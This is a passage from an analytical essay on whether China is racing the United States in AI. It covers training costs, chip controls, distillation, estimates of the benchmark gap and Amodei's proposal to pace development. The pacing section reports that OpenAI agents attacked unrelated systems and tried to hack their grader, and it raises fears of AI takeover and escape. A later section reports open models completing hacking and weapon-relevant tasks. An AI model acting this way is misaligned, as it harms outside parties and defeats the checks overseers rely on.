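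The $3 million is believable if it covers only chip time for a single training run. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would pay for 2,000 GPUs for about a month. Tom's Hardware objected that buying 2,000 H100s would cost $6 million. The correct figure is $60 million, but Lee has said that 01.AI rented its GPUs. His comparison with GPT-4 is less fair, because OpenAI had released that model a year and a half earlier and developers had since learned a lot about training models more cheaply.

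*Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes methods much like DeepSeek's, including a mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit arithmetic. Three of every four attention layers, the parts of the model that draw on earlier text, cover only nearby words, and some of the remaining layers share a cache. Together these changes cut memory use by up to 82.8 per cent. 01.AI also reorganised how it ran the model so that its GPUs were busy 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 70 per cent in typical systems. All these changes would have been worth making even with unlimited access to chips.

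### DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026

DeepSeek kept its general cost-saving methods in its V4 models. They still use a mixture-of-experts design, and they compress the cache further than before. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, about 3 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent in V3. But DeepSeek had fitted one rule to the H800, a limit on how many servers a token could visit, and it dropped that limit in V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

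V4's main improvement is handling very long texts, which agents need when they work on a task for hours. The model merges the cached results for groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers then use only the most relevant entries, while others compress the text more heavily and use all the resulting entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much calculation for each new token as the earlier V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache. These savings help DeepSeek, which is short of chips, but they would also lower costs for a company with enough chips.

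DeepSeek used its greater efficiency to train on a larger scale rather than to cut training costs. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters used for each token, so V4-Pro needed about three times as much as V3. This fits Liang's wish for larger models better than a wish to save money.

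DeepSeek also found a way for chips to do more of their calculating while they exchange data. It splits the experts into small groups, so that one group can calculate while the data for the next is still travelling. This ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional method. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion calculations per second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion would therefore need links of roughly 160 gigabytes per second, and faster ones would add little. Good software can make up for much of the performance a chip loses when its maker slows its links. The American rule of November 2026 is instead based on total processing performance, which is harder to replace with software.

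Moonshot responded to the chip controls mainly by renting Nvidia chips abroad. It says original changes to the architecture improved its Kimi K3 model. But a company that can rent good chips has less need to design its models around bad ones, so those changes are hard to attribute to the controls.

Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters, is delayed. In late November 2026 the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports that Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. GLM-5.4 came out four days after the new American rule took effect, so Z.ai must have begun work on the design earlier, perhaps because chips were already scarce or to lower its costs.

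### Training on Huawei chips

Chip limits led more directly to the move to Huawei's Ascend chips than to most of the efficiency work. Developers have spent years building their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. DeepSeek is now rewriting its software for CANN, Huawei's alternative, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. A company that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have little commercial reason to do this, though the pressure to switch comes from Beijing as well as Washington.

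In DeepSeek's tests, V4's new communication method worked on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, although the version it published is for Nvidia. The reported gains came from running models, and training one is much harder. A company can run a finished model on many small, separate groups of chips, but training may require thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest.

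Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

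Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, the controls will have helped Huawei win customers who would probably have otherwise stayed with Nvidia. Meanwhile, engineers moving software to new chips have less time to improve the models.

### How much distillation may have saved

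Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is another explanation for Chinese companies' low costs. It lets a developer skip some of the expensive work of finding out how to produce such answers. The technique is ordinary. DeepSeek used its own R1 model to teach V3, and Lee told 36Kr, in the interview that KrASIA translated, that the value of very large models lies in teaching smaller ones. The dispute is over Chinese companies using American models for this without permission.

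In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract the step-by-step reasoning that it hides from users, and linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot.

GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian report, says Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models do learn from the answers of American ones. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately answered Reuters' questions in November. Moonshot had denied in July that distillation was behind Kimi K3's performance, and Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories reject distillation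 as the explanation for their progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with much cheaper Chinese models, so it suits them to say that copying made the low prices possible. But they can also see how customers use their services, which outsiders can't. The Chinese companies would lose prestige, and possibly investors, if they admitted that their best results came from someone else's model.

Two hundred million exchanges could make a real difference, since 01.AI used about 1.6 million examples, less than a hundredth as many, to teach Yi-Lightning to follow instructions. But the total covers several companies, and Anthropic only suspects that the exchanges were for distillation. An exchange can also be anything from a single line to a long piece of work, and nobody outside the companies knows how many were used to train a model.

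The effect on cost is even less certain. Post-training, where distillation helps most directly, accounted for only 0.2 per cent of V3's published GPU hours, so learning from another company's model could have saved little there. It could save much more on research and on creating good examples, which the $5.6 million leaves out. It might also let a developer reach the same quality with a smaller model or a shorter main training run.

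The best evidence that distillation matters comes from people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot, who told Reuters that American safeguards against it had slowed both companies' work. This doesn't contradict Moonshot's denial, which was about Kimi K3, but it suggests that the company has used distillation for something. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with the same safeguards. But distillation can't explain the small cache in DeepSeek's V4 or the 8-bit training of its V3. DeepSeek published those methods, and they work whatever text a company trains on.

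### American companies use many of the same methods

Google researchers published work on mixture-of-experts language models years before the controls began. 01.AI based Yi-Lightning's router on one of their methods, and *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* lists Microsoft's Phi-3 among other recent mixture-of-experts work. Meta's Llama reduces its cache by letting several parts of the model share entries, although this saves less than DeepSeek's method. Nvidia offered software for 8-bit training before DeepSeek trained V3 that way. DeepSeek's V4 uses a technique from OpenAI's 2025 work that lets parts of the model ignore earlier text when none of it is useful.

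American companies had these ideas without facing any chip controls, so the controls can't have been necessary to produce them. But the controls may have pushed Chinese companies to take the ideas further. DeepSeek's engineers write that V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit numbers in training. Meta had enough chips to use a simpler, dense design for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed nearly ten times as much calculation per token as V3.

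But Alibaba, which was subject to the same chip controls as DeepSeek, also chose a dense design for Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they build their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much more efficient DeepSeek's are.

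## How far behind Chinese models are, and whether motives matter

In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to ten months behind the best American ones, depending on what researchers tested and how they measured the gap. That lead gives the United States some room to slow down, but less than the extra year or two that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes pacing would provide. Lee's first claim, that profit comes before winning the race, adds little to that room, because the pursuit of profit can also lead companies to race.

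### Measuring the gap in months

To work out how far behind a model is, researchers take its score on a set of tests, find the first American model that scored at least as high, and count the time since that model came out.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, made this calculation for open-weight models in December 2026. The best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By 3 December, 29 days after Kimi's release, no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. These figures come from Head Topics' Japanese summary of Raschka's work.

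The gap grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release will be much smaller than one made just before the next.

Test scores are also uncertain, so researchers have to decide what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had scored 149.7 the previous November, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days after GPT-5.1, scored 153.5. If Kimi has to match or beat the older model's score, its gap is measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release and is about five months. Epoch AI's main method is more generous. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as level if it wins in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By that rule, open models trailed closed ones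 by an average of four months between January and May 2026. When Epoch required a higher score, the average was six months.

The average difference in scores over the same period was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The same data can therefore support a headline figure of either four months or seven months.

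### Why the estimates disagree

Lee's estimate of six to 12 months is longer than Raschka's three, but the two don't necessarily measure the same thing.

Some estimates compare countries and others compare open models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Comparing open and closed models usually gives a similar result, because most of the best open models are Chinese, but it could miss a strong Chinese model that its developer keeps closed. This made little difference in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower on Epoch's index than the open Kimi K2.6, which came out the same day.

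The choice of tests affects the estimated gap more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model for tests they know, and Epoch says there is evidence that open-model developers do more of this. So private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also expected Kimi K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He judged it at least four months behind and most likely six.

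The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. A few months earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to seven months. On short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the older GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

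The gap AISI measured had been six to 10 months for most of 2025, so Chinese developers seemed to be catching up. But two closed American models made unusually large advances in cybersecurity in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat those advances. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

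The Stanford AI Index 2026 seems to show a much smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the difference between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7 per cent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. For example, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5 per cent higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index after more than eight months.

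Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch's. The estimate applies to models running on large data-centre systems. The best open model that fits on a single server scores much lower, so someone running a downloaded model in an office is more than four months behind.

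| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, November 2026 | Chinese open models and the biggest American companies' models | 6–12 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open and closed models, general tests | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general tests | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, general tests | 7 months on average |
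| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Best open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, scores | 2.7 per cent |

The lower half of Lee's range is reasonable for cybersecurity and for unfamiliar work, but none of the 2026 estimates reaches 12 months. All of them may understate the American lead, because they can only include models that outsiders can test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sometimes use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. These unreleased models matter a great deal to a race if stronger models help researchers build their successors.

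Mowshowitz also points out that although Chinese models are fewer months behind than before, each month of lag now represents more progress.

### How the race story spread in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council issued a national plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces how companies, defence contractors and officials then used the idea of a race. Soon the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS were comparing the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

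Technology companies used the idea to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition.

Defence companies used the story of an AI race with China to argue for more spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. People who promoted the race also profited from it, but this doesn't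 show that the story won them the contracts, since the Pentagon had other reasons to want AI.

The idea of a race to AGI came later. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for much more AI spending and tighter limits on chipmaking tools for China. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. According to Transformer, several research groups and donors, including Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped spread these beliefs. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.

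Investors could benefit too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly grew to manage more than $1.5 billion.

Under Biden, people used the same story to justify keeping chips from China, and under Trump they have also used it to justify lighter regulation at home. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House adviser David Sacks argued that its success showed the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mowshowitz thinks many people want every good Chinese model to be a repeat of DeepSeek's breakthrough, often because they oppose regulation.

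The story spread through Washington well before there was much evidence about what Chinese companies wanted, and the people telling it were often those with the most to gain from it. Some of them were surely sincere, as Transformer acknowledges, and a story that benefits the people telling it can still be true.

### The argument about pacing

The best-known recent argument for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. Amodei has long warned about China and called for tighter chip controls, and he now argues that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

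He gives two main reasons. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been helping to build its successors, and he fears that its development could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

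Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
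- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

Amodei writes that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on chips and chipmaking tools, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation.

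However much the United States slows down, the time it gains for safety work before China catches up can't exceed its lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed, while China keeps improving as fast as before. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after a year. In that year the United States makes six months' worth of progress, so it gains six months for safety work. If it cuts its speed to a quarter instead, China catches up after eight months, in which the United States makes two months' worth of progress, so the gain is again six months.

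Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the longest estimate of the lead in the table is 12 months. By his reasoning, democracies can't get that much time by themselves unless they first widen the lead. Otherwise they need China to slow down too, so his third step matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI objected in a December 2026 reply that nobody can say how large a lead would permit a slowdown. Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. If so, widening the lead could become a permanent reason to put off slowing down. One way to widen it is to let AI speed up its own development in the United States, which is among the things Amodei wants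 to slow.

Qian thinks this comes from anxiety as much as from evidence. American policymakers, she argues, treat every Chinese strength as a sign that China is about to win, even when it has little to do with frontier models. She goes through several examples:

| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| Researchers are returning from America | Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. |
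| China generates about twice as much electricity | Industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. |
| China has more data | Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so companies in both countries learn mostly from the same Western internet. |

Her evidence is a good answer to people who expect China to surge ahead soon, but a weaker one to Amodei, because his argument doesn't require China to speed up. If China has stayed about seven months behind while the United States advanced at full speed, the two have been advancing at about the same speed. If the United States slowed down, China could overtake it by keeping its current pace.

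Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions the importance of a small lead. Military dominance also depends on factories, energy, allies and the ability to put technology to use, so a slightly better model doesn't guarantee it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. That question is awkward for Amodei because he fears both that China will get ahead and that AI will escape its makers' control.

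Amodei also has a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. Measures against distillation and chip sales would also hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, even though OpenAI was the rival with the most to lose if the companies' ranking were frozen. Karpf's main objection, that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

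Neither government welcomed the proposal. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The Chinese reaction is easy to understand, since Amodei wants to combine cooperation with tighter chip controls. The two governments have nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

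In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law to limit how far AI could take over its own development. Amodei still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### From wanting profit to slowing down safely

If Lee is right about Chinese companies, it is tempting to conclude that the United States has no race to lose. The reasoning would go like this:

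1. Chinese AI companies mainly want profit.
2. Companies that mainly want profit don't race to build AGI.
3. If Chinese companies aren't racing, China isn't racing.
4. If China isn't racing, it won't overtake a slower United States.
5. If China won't overtake it, the United States can safely slow down.

The claim about profit is mostly right, with DeepSeek as the main exception. The inference that companies seeking profit aren't racing is much weaker. The best evidence against it is that Anthropic and OpenAI also have investors who expect a return, and they compete to release better models as fast as they can. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes them as sprinting to stay a few steps ahead of cheaper competitors. Chinese companies compete in the same way. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and three days later Alibaba showed a new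 Qwen model that it said was second only to Anthropic's Fable. This competition can put pressure on both companies to shorten their safety tests even if they don't care about AGI. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom".

A profit-seeking company may still race differently from one that mainly wants to be first. It has a reason to stop when the next model would cost more than customers will pay, as Lee's own company did. It might also accept a rule that slows it and its competitors equally, since it would save money without losing customers to them. Somebody would still have to restrain such companies, but these are reasons to expect that to be easier.

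Whatever the companies' motives, the Chinese state could probably make them change their research, since it has already made companies give up Nvidia chips they had ordered. It could merge teams, give one company most of the country's best chips or pay for training runs that investors wouldn't fund. An American slowdown might encourage Beijing to do this if Chinese leaders saw a chance to get ahead. But the state couldn't quickly make up for the chips China lacks, and the new American rule on foreign data centres has made the shortage worse.

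China could also catch up without racing. A fast follower that keeps improving its products will close the gap while the leader waits, regardless of the follower's views on AGI. This is the main weakness in using Lee's first claim to argue for a slowdown.

If Lee is right that the United States is way ahead on breakthroughs, the calculation above overstates how quickly China would overtake a slower United States, though nobody knows by how much. If American companies released less, Chinese companies would have fewer proven methods to copy and fewer answers from American models to train on. They might close most of the gap quickly and then slow down, since they would have to make the next discoveries themselves. However, DeepSeek has shown that it can develop important methods itself, and AI that helps with research could also make discoveries easier for companies that are behind.

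Finally, keeping the lead would not make everyone safe. A capable model can do harm even if its developer wanted only to sell subscriptions. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

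Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and users can remove most of the safeguards. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A slowdown that let Chinese open models catch up would shorten that time. But it could also delay dangerous abilities everywhere, because open models usually gain them after closed ones. Going faster doesn't protect Americans from a dangerous model that anyone can download, and it may make one appear sooner.

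### What a formal model of a race adds

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model helps separate what a rival wants from how close it is.

Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. If the winner chooses 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

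A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 minus *e* if its rival wins without one, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The researchers call *e* enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by 0.3. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If *e* is 0.5 and the leader chooses 0.8, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.5 and score about 0.5. It would score only 0.4 (0.8 multiplied by 0.5) by letting the leader win, so it cuts safety and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower scores 0.3 either way and has nothing to gain from overtaking. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is its lead divided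 by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster when the leader chooses that level:

| Enmity (*e*) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages come from invented numbers and aren't forecasts. When *e* is 1, the leader can give up exactly its lead in exchange for safety, which is Amodei's limit. When *e* is lower, the leader can give up more than its lead, because the follower would rather let a careful leader win than risk overtaking it. This pattern is the best argument that Lee's first claim matters.

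But wanting profit doesn't always mean a low *e*. A company that expects to sell a cheap copy has a low *e*, but if the first company to build AGI would take the whole market, a rival that cared only about money would have an *e* close to 1. Lee thinks the first company is unlikely to crush the others. That prediction is much less certain than his first claim, and the claim's relevance to pacing depends heavily on it. The American and Chinese governments also have their own *e*, which has little to do with company profits.

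Armstrong and his colleagues also found that danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win. Public rankings of AI models provide some of this information every week. Independent evaluators could also show whether a rival is taking the precautions it promised. Teams in Armstrong's model of the race can't make binding promises, so we can learn little from it about how much such checks would help.

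The researchers gave both teams the same enmity, but one can extend their model to a leader who misjudges its rival. If the lead is still 0.3 and the follower's true *e* is 0.3, a leader who wrongly believes *e* is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, when it could have avoided the risk entirely. If the leader makes the opposite mistake and chooses full safety against a follower whose true *e* is 1, the follower cuts its safety to just under 0.7 and wins, with a chance of disaster slightly above 30 per cent.

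In this example, overestimating a rival's hostility is more likely to end in disaster, while underestimating it means losing the race. People who think a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster can therefore accept Lee's description of Chinese companies and still refuse to slow down.
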